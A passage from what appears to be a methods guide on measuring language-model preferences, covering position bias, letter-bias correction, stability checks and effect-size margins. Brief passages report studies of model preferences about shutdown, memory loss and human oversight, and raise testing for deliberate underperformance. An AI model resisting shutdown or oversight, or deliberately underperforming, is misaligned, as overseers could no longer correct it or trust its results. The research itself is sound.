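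Two models can reach the same spread in opposite ways. Suppose each answers 100 four-option items in the four rotations, which makes 400 answers.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Items that flip | 60 | 15 |
| Answers to flipping items | 96 A, 48 each for B, C and D | 51 A, 3 each for B, C and D |
| Answers to stable items | 40 for each letter | 85 for each letter |
| All answers | 136 A, 88 each for B, C and D | 136 A, 88 each for B, C and D |
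| Positional skew | 0.087 | 0.346 |
| Flip rate × skew | 0.60 × 0.087 = 0.052 | 0.15 × 0.346 = 0.052 |

The two models have identical letter totals, but the first changes its choice on most items and favours A only slightly, while the second chooses consistently on 85 items and answers A almost every time on the other 15. An evaluator could study those 15 items separately, but the first model's problem affects the whole set.

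Real models show similar contrasts. Ok and colleagues found nearly the same spread for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on one benchmark and Llama-3.2-3B on another, with opposite combinations of the two factors. In *Maya a1*, one model trained on shuffled options changed its answer on 10.7% of the 12-option items, yet its accuracy did not detectably depend on the correct option's slot. The version trained without shuffling changed its answer only slightly more often, on 13.0% of items, but its accuracy did detectably depend on the slot.

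The study by Ok and colleagues covers 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. Across model-benchmark pairs, the rank correlation with accuracy was −0.95 for flip rate and −0.33 for skew. The first correlation is partly arithmetic, because the model gets a flipping item wrong at least once. A model that is right 95% of the time on four-option questions can therefore flip on at most 4 × 5% = 20% of them. This limit has no effect below 75% accuracy, but the correlation there was still −0.88 on four-option benchmarks.

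Another of their results should apply to questions about preferences, even though these have no correct answers. Flips were concentrated on items where the model's top two options had similar probabilities, as one would expect from Buchanan and Foster's results on portfolios of equal utility. A high flip rate in a preference study may therefore mean that the evaluator wrote closely matched options rather than that the model is unusually sensitive to order.

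When the evaluator samples replies, random variation can also inflate the flip rate. Suppose a model chooses one content with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1, whatever the order. Four replies, one per order, will all agree only 24% of the time, so 76% of such items would appear to flip even though order has no effect. Ok and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most probable letter. For three closed GPT models, from which they could only collect replies, they also repeated one order. Reordering changed answers about as often as repetition for two of the three, and for GPT-6 Luna the rates were 21.0% with reordering and 16.8% with repetition. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) subtracts the flip rate for repeated identical prompts from the flip rate for reordered ones.

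### Estimating a letter bias and dividing it out

An evaluator who has token probabilities can also try to correct for letter bias by calculation, without asking every item in every order. The best-known method is PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023 alongside their findings on letter bias. It estimates a *prior*, the probability that the model gives each letter before the content of the options has any effect. The version that Ok and colleagues tested works as follows.

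1. Set aside a few items (5% in their tests) and ask each one in all K rotations, recording the probability of every letter.
2. For each of these items, average every letter's log-probability over the rotations, convert the averages back to probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1. Each letter has held each content once, so the contents add the same amount to every letter, and only the model's preference among the letters remains.
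3. Average the results over the items that were set aside. This is the prior.
4. Ask each remaining item in a single order, divide each letter's probability by its prior and rescale.

Suppose the prior is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of the other letters, and a model answers a new item as follows.

| | A (W) | B (X) | C (Y) | D (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probability | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
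| Divided by the prior | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Rescaled | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The correction changes the answer from W to X. With 1,000 items, the method takes 50 × 4 + 950 = 1,150 calls, compared with 4,000 for full rotation.

The saving depends on the assumption that each letter shifts the log-probabilities by the same amount on every item. If that were true and the estimate were exact, the corrected choices would never change with the order of the options. But they changed almost as often as before correction. Under PriDe, 3.5% of the items stopped flipping and 2.7% started. Ok and colleagues did not determine how much of the remaining flipping comes from errors in the prior and how much from bias that differs between items.

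### Multiplying an order by its reversal

With more than two options, the reversal product still multiplies each content's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order, and picks the content with the largest product. In the item above, the first order is W X Y Z. Suppose the reversed order gives these probabilities.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.40 (A) | 0.35 (B) | 0.15 (C) | 0.10 (D) |
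| Reversed order | 0.20 (D) | 0.30 (C) | 0.20 (B) | 0.30 (A) |
| Product | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

X wins again. But with four options these two orders aren't balanced, because W appears only under A and D, and X only under B and C. Multiplying probabilities adds log-probabilities, so W's total includes the model's preferences for the letters A and D, and X's includes those for B and C.

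Showing options W, X, Y and Z in that order and then in reverse cancels a letter preference that falls steadily from A to D. If the letters add 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9 nats, the two amounts each option receives sum to zero. The reversal does not cancel a preference for A alone. If A adds 0.9 nats and each other letter subtracts 0.3, W and Z each receive +0.6 over the two orders, and X and Y each receive −0.6. Ok and colleagues found that on four-option questions, about half of a model's letter preference, measured by its standard deviation, remains after pairing the two orders. A full rotation would have removed all of it.

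### Fewer flips and the same wrong option

Ok and colleagues compared the two methods on benchmarks with three or more options. The changes in flip rate and skew below are calculated from their average log changes. The placement range is how much accuracy changes when the correct option moves from one letter to another on every item.

| Method | Flip rate | Positional skew | Placement range (points) | Accuracy (points) | Items fixed on a wrong option (points) |
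|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | no change | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe changes where the unstable answers fall, while the reversal product mostly changes how many there are. The two methods have similar effects on the placement range, but the difference matters when comparing models. Without correction, 15.4% of model pairs on a benchmark changed rank depending on which rotation was used. PriDe left that figure unchanged, and the reversal product lowered it to 10.6%.

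A lower flip rate is not necessarily an improvement, as the last column shows. If a model picks a wrong option in three rotations and the correct one in the fourth, combining orders will probably make it pick the wrong option every time, so the item stops flipping. About two in five of the flips that the reversal product removed became consistently wrong answers. In nine out of ten of those cases, the wrong option was already the model's most frequent choice across the orders.

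A preference study has no wrong option, but correcting for slot bias can still make a weak preference look firm. Suppose a model's average log-odds favour X over its nearest rival by 0.1 nats, and slot bias makes its choice change with the order of the options. Averaging over the orders gives X every time. A majority vote over a fixed set of orders has a flip rate of zero by construction, even if the model is almost indifferent. Studies should therefore calculate the flip rate from the uncorrected answers and the strength of the preference from the averaged log-odds.

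### The slot-sum check

Evaluators sometimes need to know whether the contents of the options affected the choice at all. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested whether models could recognise the correct option on a Ukrainian examination for judges when the question was hidden. A model that tends to pick the last slot would do well whenever the correct option was there, so Ovcharov placed the correct option in each of the four slots in turn and measured accuracy for each placement.

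Suppose a model ignores the content of the options and picks the four slots with probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.45. Its accuracy is 0.10 when the correct option is in the first slot, 0.20 when it is in the second, and so on. Because the model always picks one slot, the four accuracies add up to 1 however strong the slot preference is. A sum above 1 is evidence that the content of the correct option makes the model more likely to pick it.

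| Model, 400 questions | Gap between best and worst slot | Sum of the four accuracies | Mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 0.180 | 1.085 | 0.271 (0.239 to 0.304) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.528 | 1.427 | 0.357 (0.325 to 0.389) |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.085 | 2.009 | 0.502 (0.461 to 0.542) |

Sonnet's accuracy was 0.122 when the correct option was at A and 0.650 when it was at D, which suggests that position affected its choices. It also responded to the options' contents, since its accuracies at the four positions sum to well above 1. Nova Pro's sum is slightly above 1, but the interval for its mean accuracy includes 0.25, the value for a model that ignores the contents.

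For a larger set of 8,128 questions, each asked with its options in a single order, Ovcharov calculated the score each model would get from its letter preferences alone. The calculation multiplies the share of the model's answers at each letter by the share of correct options at that letter, then adds the products. Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of the questions and scored 0.292, apparently better than chance. But A was correct 29% of the time, and the model's letter preferences alone would have scored 0.287, so they account for almost all of its score.

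The check also works for preferences. The evaluator puts the cautious portfolio in each slot in turn and adds up the rates at which the model picks it. With two options, this is the rule that the probabilities from a cell and its reversal add up to 1. With more, the evaluator should calculate the sum for every content, since one content can have a sum of 1 even when the model has preferences. With four options under full rotation, the sums always add up to 4, and a model with sums of 2.2, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 has clear preferences even though its second content passes the check.

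### When correction can replace the extra orders

Dividing out a prior is reasonable when the evaluator has token probabilities, there are many similar items, and the result is an average over all of them. Exam benchmarks often meet these conditions. The evaluator should still run the full rotation on a random sample of items and check that the corrected single-order results agree with the full-rotation results.

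Correction can't replace the extra orders in several common cases:

- The interface returns only text. For that situation, Didenko and colleagues call reordering the options the only viable remedy.
- The report makes claims about individual items. PriDe left the flip rate unchanged, so a corrected answer to one item may still depend on the order.
- The options are close in value. Bias matters most there, and because it varies between sets of items, as Buchanan and Foster found, a single prior would correct some of them by the wrong amount.
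- The labels have changed since the evaluator estimated the prior. When Ovcharov replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits, Sonnet's rate of choosing the first slot stayed at about 9%, but its rate for the last slot ranged from 31% to 48%.

In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) measured how much it helps to test extra option orders. They gave two small Qwen models 1,200 four-option exam questions, each with its options in the four rotations and the four reversed rotations.

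| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one order | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| Gain from averaging two orders | +3.5 points | +3.2 points |
| Gain from averaging four orders | +5.3 points | +3.8 points |
| Answers that differ between a forward and a reversed order | 41.6% | 27.7% |
| The same after averaging four of each | 19.3% | 15.3% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the second order. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports even less benefit from using many orders. A majority vote over 24 random orders changed the accuracy of two models by only +1.4 and −0.1 points. But a preference study needs balance more than accuracy. After two of the four rotations, each content has appeared in only two slots, and part of the slot bias remains. The evaluator should therefore complete all four rotations even if the last two hardly change the accuracy. The last row shows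 that even after a complete rotation, 15% to 19% of the averaged answers still depended on whether the rotation ran forwards or backwards.

Khan and colleagues also asked whether a fixed computing budget is better used for extra orders or for storing the model's weights more precisely. They measured computation by the bytes of weights read in each pass through the model. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 6 cut the bytes read per pass to 39% of the original with no loss of accuracy. Two orders at 6 bits read 22% fewer bytes than one order at 16 bits and scored 4.1 and 3.2 points higher for the two models. The advantage disappeared at 4 bits, where four orders read slightly more bytes than one 16-bit pass and scored no higher. These figures come from simulated compression of two very small models.

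Compression also poses a risk in preference studies, because the compressed model may not behave like the original. In the smaller Qwen model, the questions most sensitive to order at 16 bits were largely different from those at 4 bits, with a rank correlation of only 0.20. An evaluator who wants to describe a particular model should test it at the precision people use and find other ways to reduce the number of calls.

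Most evaluators have to choose between more orders and more items. With token probabilities and 4,000 calls, an evaluator can run 1,000 four-option items in four orders, 500 in eight or 166 in all 24. If good items are easy to write, the first plan is usually best, because variation between items usually contributes most of the error in an average. The four orders would come from a Williams square, with a fresh shuffle for each item. If there are only 100 items, running all 24 orders takes 2,400 calls, which is within the limit.

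## Checking that a content effect is stable and is about the content

Averaging over orders, labels and codes gives one number for one way of asking a question. If the portfolio question yields a content effect of 0.9 nats towards caution, but the effect disappears when the evaluator writes "savings plan" instead of "portfolio", it would be a mistake to call the model cautious. A content effect is *stable* if it keeps its sign, and roughly its size, when the evaluator changes something that should not affect the preference, such as the pair of reversed cells, the set of labels, the wording, the language, the day or the way of asking. An effect can fail this test only if the evaluator has decided in advance how large a change counts as a failure.

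### Deciding whether an effect has changed

The requirement is rough rather than exact equality because, with enough repeated calls, a test will reject exact equality even when the discrepancy is too small to matter. For this reason, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), which compares offers of flights, apartments and hotels both directly and through intermediate offers and checks whether the results agree, reports the size of the disagreement separately from the evidence that it exists.

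Suppose an evaluator asks the same items in five wordings and gets content effects of 0.9, 0.7, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 nats, each with a standard error of 0.15 because the replies are random. If wording made no difference, the standard deviation of the five estimates would be about 0.15, but it is 0.34. Subtracting the variances leaves 0.34² − 0.15² ≈ 0.09, so wording contributes a standard deviation of about 0.30 nats.

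The mean over the five wordings is 0.74 nats. If the claim covers only these wordings, the standard error is 0.15/√5 = 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 0.87. If it also covers other wordings that the evaluator could equally have used, the standard error is 0.34/√5 = 0.15, and with only five wordings the 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 1.16. Narrowing that interval would take more wordings, since more replies would hardly change it.

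An estimate can have the wrong sign by chance, even when the effect is stable. If the true effect is 1.5 standard errors above zero in each of 20 versions, at least one estimate will be negative about 75% of the time. The results show a change of sign only if the interval for that version lies wholly on the other side of zero, and they show too large a change in size only if the interval for the difference lies wholly outside the tolerance. If an interval crosses the boundary, the evaluator needs more data.

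The table ranks the checks by how much damage a failure does, with the worst at the top.

| What the evaluator changes | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| Only the time of the run | Nobody can reproduce the number, and the other checks are hard to interpret |
| The pair of reversed cells | The effect depends on layout, or the model misreads the instructions |
| The labels or response codes | Part of the effect belongs to particular symbols |
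| The words, keeping what they stand for | The preference is for a word |
| The phrasing of the whole question | The preference holds only for some phrasings |
| The language | The preference may be real in one language and absent in another |
| The way of asking | The result describes forced choices and little else |

If a check in one of the top three rows fails, the average cannot be trusted as a content effect. If a check further down fails, the effect may still be real, but the evaluator has to make a narrower claim about it. The second check needs no extra data in a fully crossed design, which already gives four estimates from separate pairs of cells. For the other checks, the evaluator should run a complete set of cells in every version, because changing the labels or language can also change the bias.

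### A preference for a word

In *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random* (2026), Alonso asked 42 models to choose between two ordinary words, such as "sweet" and "bitter", and reply with their choice. Across both word orders, the models chose "sweet" in 90.6% of 802 replies. The paper is a single-author technical report. It has only ten replies for each model, pair and order, so its totals across all models are much more reliable than its figures for any one model.

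Balancing the order removes the advantage of coming first, which was large here. Models chose the first word 67.5% of the time, even though each word came first equally often. But "sweet" is both the content being tested and the answer the model gives. The 90.6% could come from a preference for sweet tastes, the word's pleasant associations, or a tendency to produce that word after this kind of prompt. Alonso tested one simple explanation, that models choose the more common word. Word frequency accounted for about 5% of the variation between the 30 pairs, and the more common word was chosen more often in only 19 of them. Other properties of the words could still explain the result, such as how typical each one is as a one-word answer.

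The results also changed with the sentence before the question. A sentence about black coffee raised the share of "bitter" from 10.1% to 99.8%. A sentence about a bakery case, which Alonso had expected to favour "sweet", lowered the share of "sweet" from 90.3% to 38.3%. These shifts are better evidence that the bare question is ambiguous than that the models have no taste for sweetness. A settled taste should be harder to reverse, but after a sentence about coffee, "Choose one: sweet or bitter" may look like a request to describe the coffee.

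An evaluator can separate the word from the taste in several ways:

- Use neutral response codes, with 1 for "sweet" and 2 for "bitter" in half the cells and the reverse in the other half. This removes any advantage in producing the word, but the model still reads it.
- Describe the things without the words, for example "coffee with two spoonfuls of sugar" and "coffee without sugar". A preference for the taste should survive this, and a preference for the word should not.
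- Use the words as names, for example for two cafés called Sweet and Bitter, and exchange their menus between cells. A preference that follows the name through both menus belongs to the word.
- Swap the words' roles by asking which option to avoid.

The last test can separate the pull towards the word "sweet" (*w*) from the preference for the taste (*p*), both in nats. The log-odds of replying "sweet" are *w* + *p* when the question asks which to have and *w* − *p* when it asks which to avoid, so half their sum is *w* and half their difference is *p*. In the table, a model replies "sweet" 90.6% of the time (2.27 nats) to the first question, and the replies to the second question are invented.

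| "Sweet" as the one to have | "Sweet" as the one to avoid | Pull of the word (*w*) | Preference for the taste (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.6% | 88% | 2.13 | 0.14 |
| 90.6% | 50% | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 90.6% | 12% | 0.14 | 2.13 |

All three models give the same result on the original question. The calculation assumes that the word influences the choice equally in both questions, and that the model doesn't overlook "avoid". A model that does overlook it would match the first row regardless of its preference. The evaluator can check for this by asking a question of the same form with an obvious answer, such as whether to avoid fresh or spoiled milk. Huang's study of yes/no answers used the same idea when it crossed "approve" with "oppose".

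### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

A paraphrase check needs a pass mark and a wording that should produce a different result. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, has both. Before the analysis, it required each model to repeat its choices between the same two films with an average consistency of at least 0.95 over ten repeats. It then gave four large models four wordings of the preference question, with 4,000 comparisons per wording, and compared the film rankings. The fourth wording was about a film's fit with an audience instead of its merit, and the study expected it to produce a different ranking. If all four rankings agreed, the model's choices might not depend on the question, and agreement between the first three would be much weaker evidence.

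In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) describe an apparently stable preference that broke down. Their 960 investment prompts offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. They gave the prompts to 30 models and studied one, the small Qwen3-4B, in detail. When the prompt set no deadline, that model kept its preference after the two options swapped positions.

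With a deadline of between one and five years, only the six-month option could pay out in time. The model still chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time, and its choices followed position rather than reflecting uncertainty. Changing the label format made almost no difference, so the model would have passed a stability check that varied only the format. Changing the size of the later reward also made almost no difference, but this isn't informative either, since a chooser who understood the deadline would also ignore a reward that arrives too late.

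Passing the order swap without a deadline was therefore a poor predictor of how the model behaved with one. Even that pass is in some doubt, because an appendix to the same study describes the choices without a deadline as position-sensitive too. Among the other models, only commercial frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models in that group did so by following a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

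A stability check should therefore include changes that ought to shift the model's answer. In the portfolio study, the evaluator could raise the cautious portfolio's return from 5% to 11% without changing its risk. If the content effect stays at 0.9 nats, the model is probably not weighing return against risk.

Results from translation are harder to interpret. Translation replaces every word, so an effect that persists after translation is unlikely to depend on a particular English token. But translated words have their own associations (the German word for "sweet" also means "cute"), so a change in the effect may come from the words rather than the model's preferences. Position bias also differs between languages, as Li and colleagues found with exam questions.

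### Repeating the measurement

The most careful evidence on repetition comes from a study of models judging arithmetic, not from a study of preferences. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, set pass marks in advance and kept to them. In one campaign, a model read part of the working in four candidate solutions and gave the probability that each was correct. When they repeated the measurement in the same run, the median rank correlation between the two orderings of the solutions was 0.400, below the required 0.90.

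Yet the probabilities behind these rankings were nearly the same each time, with a median change of 0.007. The candidates were almost tied, so a tiny fluctuation was enough to reorder them. In about 84% of the tasks, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, and the median gap between the two closest probabilities was about 3 in 10 billion. The 0.400 therefore strongly suggests that a ranking was the wrong summary, and it is only weak evidence that the judge was erratic. More sampling would not have helped much, since the ranking never reached the pass mark in simulations with up to 500 samples per measurement.

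When a preference study ranks outcomes that a model values about equally, the order of the individual items can change from run to run even if the average content effect is steady. The evaluator should check the stability of whichever of the two the report relies on.

In the second campaign, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 requests unchanged after a day, each asking for a ranking of ten candidates. Only 78 rankings were identical to the originals, short of the required 99. But the top candidate was the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of all pairwise orderings agreed, so the same responses could have looked almost perfectly stable under a different measure.

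In a follow-up, the median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days, so the day's delay was not the cause. A second round over five days gave almost the same result. Four providers had same-day medians between 74% and 88%, although the temperature was zero wherever Zhu and Zhang describe the settings in full. Agreement rose to about 99% when they ran an open model on their own server, but fell to 89% when the server was handling other requests at the same time.

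The time of collection can still affect results, as it did when Huang and Zhang collected replies from Gemini 3.5 Flash at two different times. The model behind a name can also change. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which applies methods from stated-preference economics to language models, notes that its two newest models were available only under undated names, so a later run might reach a different model. An evaluator should first repeat a sample of prompts on the same day to measure the ordinary variation, then repeat them on another day and check whether the replies differ by more than that. The evaluator should also know the ordinary variation before setting a pass mark. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a trial with about 2% of their calls would have shown that neither of their pass marks could be met.

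An earlier version of Zhu and Zhang's judge was not stable when the response codes changed. The model answered A or B, and one of the letters meant "correct". When Zhu and Zhang swapped the letters' meanings, the median rank correlation was −0.632, so the candidates tended to come out in reverse order. They then asked every question under both mappings and averaged the log-odds, which cancels this bias within each candidate. The model's bias remained about as large as before, and any study that used only one mapping would have included it in the result.

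### Agreement between ways of asking

An *instrument* in this literature is a format for eliciting a preference, and forced choice is one of several. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the outcomes and the models the same and changed only the instrument. The 15 outcomes concerned the models themselves and included shutdown, loss of memory between conversations and human oversight. Eight models responded to each outcome through five instruments, five times each:

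- a forced choice between two described states;
- two "ramps", in which a model collects points until a rising cost makes it stop, with the cost given in numbers in one and in words in the other;
- a direct question about the rate at which one outcome trades against another;
- a prediction of the model's own next choice.

Similar instruments gave similar results. Over the 15 outcomes, forced choice correlated with self-prediction at 0.99, and the numerical ramp correlated with the verbal ramp at 0.86. But forced choice correlated with the numerical ramp at 0.01 and with the verbal ramp at −0.29.

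Hung then divided the variation in the scores among its sources.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Ranking of outcomes common to all models and instruments | 17.9% |
| Changes in that ranking from one instrument to another | 29.7% |
| Differences between models that all instruments share | 2.7% |
| Differences between models that depend on the instrument | 18.6% |
| Variation between repeats | 31.1% |

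The study's main figure, 87.6%, compares the third and fourth rows. It is the share of the variation between models that depends on the instrument. In simulated data with no instrument effect, this share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%, so noise does not explain the result.

That figure applies to claims that compare models, such as "this model cares more about oversight than other models do". A claim about one model alone, such as "this model prefers oversight to free time", can also draw on the ranking that all the models share. Adding the first two rows to the comparison gives (17.9 + 2.7)/68.9, so about 30% of the variation remains when the instrument changes. This is less extreme than the main figure, but the other 70% still depends on how the question is asked.

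The same components show whether more data would help. Let *m* be the part of the model differences that all instruments share (0.0279), *i* the part that depends on the instrument (0.1963) and *e* the variation between repeats (0.3279). With *n* instruments and *r* repeats, the share of the variance in a model's measured profile that reflects *m* is

G = *m* / (*m* + *i*/*n* + *e*/(*nr*)).

The reliability coefficient is 0.051 for one instrument used once and 0.348 for the study's five instruments with five repeats each. Doubling the repeats raises it only to 0.378, while doubling the instruments raises it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, which researchers conventionally require for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each.

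The average combines outcomes with very different values. Only preferences about human oversight exceeded 0.80, at 0.894. For weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory, the study could not distinguish any consistent difference between models from noise.

There are good reasons to doubt that 87.6% holds generally. Hung wrote the study alone during a short research sprint, and the analysis of variance covers five models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes had too many missing scores. Both negative correlations in the study involve the verbal ramp. Hung had to write part of the ramp's wording, so there could be an error in its direction. The instruments may also measure different things. A forced choice compares two outcomes, while a ramp compares an outcome with points, so a model could rank outcomes clearly but give all of them little weight relative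 to points.

Agreement is better on other subjects. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five frontier models choose between pairs of possible donation recipients and also rank the recipients directly. The ranking derived from the choices and the direct ranking correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 in every model. Both methods ask outright what the model prefers, so this resembles the agreement Hung found between similar instruments. The result shows that a preference about familiar organisations can remain stable when the format changes substantially, but it doesn't show that the preference would remain stable under a ramp.

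Comparisons between models seem to be the most fragile. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten published tests of social bias to ten frontier models. The tests found bias, but they agreed no better than chance on which model was the most biased.

### Allowing the model not to choose

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) question in *Mind the Gap* whether evaluators should force a choice. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, they put first, and allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". Between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. A forced choice would have turned these neutral answers into preferences.

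They also compared these stated priorities with the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When both the abstract questions and the dilemmas forced a choice, the agreement between the two rankings of values varied widely. It improved considerably when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers and the values were ranked by the remaining answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models.

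The improvement supports the view that forced answers to abstract questions mix strong preferences with very weak ones. It also supports using forced choice in the dilemmas, because those choices agreed with the priorities the models gave when they could have declined. The later fall is harder to interpret because some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, which left few choices for building a ranking.

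The standard reply to the objection is that a forced choice measures a disposition to choose, whether or not the model would have volunteered a preference. Counterbalancing strengthens this reply because it cancels any habit of breaking ties by position, so forcing a choice cannot by itself create a content effect. If the result consistently differs from 50%, something about the options affects the choice, though it may be only a word. Models also often have to choose in practice, for example when a user asks which of two charities to support.

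But forcing a choice can make a slight leaning look decisive. Mahajan and colleagues used deterministic decoding, in which a model always gives its most probable answer. A model that favours one of two options by 0.1 nats in log-odds picks that option 52.5% of the time under ordinary sampling, but 100% of the time under deterministic decoding. Log-odds calculated from sampled replies or token probabilities show how strong the leaning is.

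They still don't show whether a model would express the preference if it could decline. Consider two invented models.

| | Forced choice: X | Neutral answer allowed: X | Y | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| Second model | 70% | 8% | 2% | 90% |

Both models have a forced-choice effect of 0.85 nats, and both effects may be perfectly reproducible, but only the first model commonly states a preference when it can give a neutral answer. If possible, an evaluator should run the test with and without the neutral answer and report both results. The neutral answer needs counterbalancing like any other option, because its position matters too, as in the Korean study. It is also an imperfect measure of indifference, because a model may have learned to answer "depends" to any question about values.

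### Whether the choices predict anything else

*Validity Without Ground Truth* treats coherent answers as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model's judgement. It leaves the question of whether a model's words match its actions to tests in which the model acts. Slama and colleagues ran such tests on their five models, in separate conversations so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

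The models' advice closely followed their measured preferences. When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the ranking implied by a model's advice correlated with its measured preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. The wording was close to that of the original question, so this is partly another test of stability. Dividing $100,000 among the recipients differs more from the original task, but the correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

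The results were different for task performance. The models answered reading-comprehension questions after being told that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no reliable relationship between preference and accuracy. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference in any model.

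This partly supports the reply in favour of forced choice. The models' choices reflected a disposition that also appeared when they gave advice, which matters to people who ask them for it. But the choices did not reliably predict whether the models worked better for some recipients than for others, so claims about effort or deliberate underperformance must be tested by measuring performance directly.

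## Setting the smallest effect size before the data are seen

An effect that passes every stability check can still be too small to matter. The *smallest effect size of interest* is the smallest content effect that would change a conclusion or a decision. The tests in the next section use it as their margin and check whether an effect lies inside or beyond it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of ten years of statistical reform, recommends that researchers choose and justify this number before they see the data.

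Evaluators can check a proposed margin by completing the sentence "if the effect were larger than this, we would...". If they can't complete it, the margin has no connection to the purpose of the evaluation.

### Where the number can come from

The best basis for choosing the smallest effect size is what the effect would do in use. Suppose a bank wants a model to recommend savings plans to 200,000 customers a year. It expects to lose $20 in complaints and transfers for each customer whose plan changes because of the model's own leaning, and removing the leaning would cost $50,000. Removal pays for itself once the leaning affects 2,500 customers, or 1.25% of the total, so the margin is 1.25 percentage points, or 0.05 nats near even odds. Lakens, in the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, gives a similar calculation from health research: if people would pay about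 $40 to avoid a day of eye irritation, a programme that costs $20 per person a year has to prevent at least half a day of irritation per person.

Readers can understand what the verdict means when the margin is set this way, but setting it requires a known use and some evidence that the model's forced choices predict its behaviour in that use. Slama and colleagues found that forced choices predicted the advice models gave but mostly did not predict their task performance. The margin also depends on how the product picks its answers. If it always picks the most probable one, a leaning of 0.05 nats decides every case that is otherwise tied and has no effect where the model clearly prefers one answer. The bank should then base its margin on the share of recommendations that change rather than on the average log-odds.

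Human judgement can supply a margin when the evaluator has no particular use in mind. In a study that Lakens describes, people filled in a mood questionnaire twice, some days apart, and then said whether their mood had changed. The scores of those who answered "a little" had changed by 0.26 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale, so 0.3 points is a defensible margin for a treatment meant to improve mood. An evaluator could do the same with a model by showing people sets of recommendations with known content effects and finding the smallest effect they notice. An evaluator could also keep the margin below the usual disagreement between human raters. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons for a margin of 3 points out of 100.

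The weakness of this approach is that a bias nobody notices in one conversation can still affect thousands of customers. Kang warns against reading a model's probabilities as the spread of opinion in a population, and this warning also applies to benchmarks taken from surveys.

A replication can take its margin from the study it repeats. The *small telescopes* method, which Lakens recommends as a starting point, sets the margin at the effect that the earlier study had only a 33% chance of detecting. Suppose an earlier study used 40 items whose content effects had a standard deviation of 1 nat. The margin would be about 0.25 nats, and a replication with 100 items would have roughly an 80% chance of ruling out effects that large if the true effect is zero. The method needs only the earlier study's sample size and standard deviation, so the margin doesn't depend on how large an effect would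 matter. If the earlier study had used only 10 items, the margin would be 0.54 nats, and a 63% preference would fall within it even if a preference of that size was important.

Convention is an even weaker basis for setting the margin. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives 0.01 as the typical margin for any response between 0 and 1. A default like this is easy to apply, but it has no connection to a given study's research question.

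The margin can also be set by comparison with known nuisance effects. Fitch tested how a small Gemma model chooses between two conflicting documents and found that it favoured the first one by 0.17 to 0.88 nats, depending on the wording of the prompt. A content effect of 0.10 nats is small by comparison, but it shifts every choice in the same direction, whereas order effects cancel when the order varies from one use to the next. This method also makes it easier for erratic models to pass, because the margin widens as a model's answers depend more on layout. It is also unclear which of Fitch's ten wordings should set the margin.

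Nuisance effects are more useful as a lower limit on the margin. Fitch's design includes contrasts that should be zero if nothing has leaked between the factors. The largest was 15.1% of the main framing effect, or about 0.16 nats. A margin much below that would imply more precision than the method has shown. Fitch's margin was 0.15, and the paper gives no reason for it.

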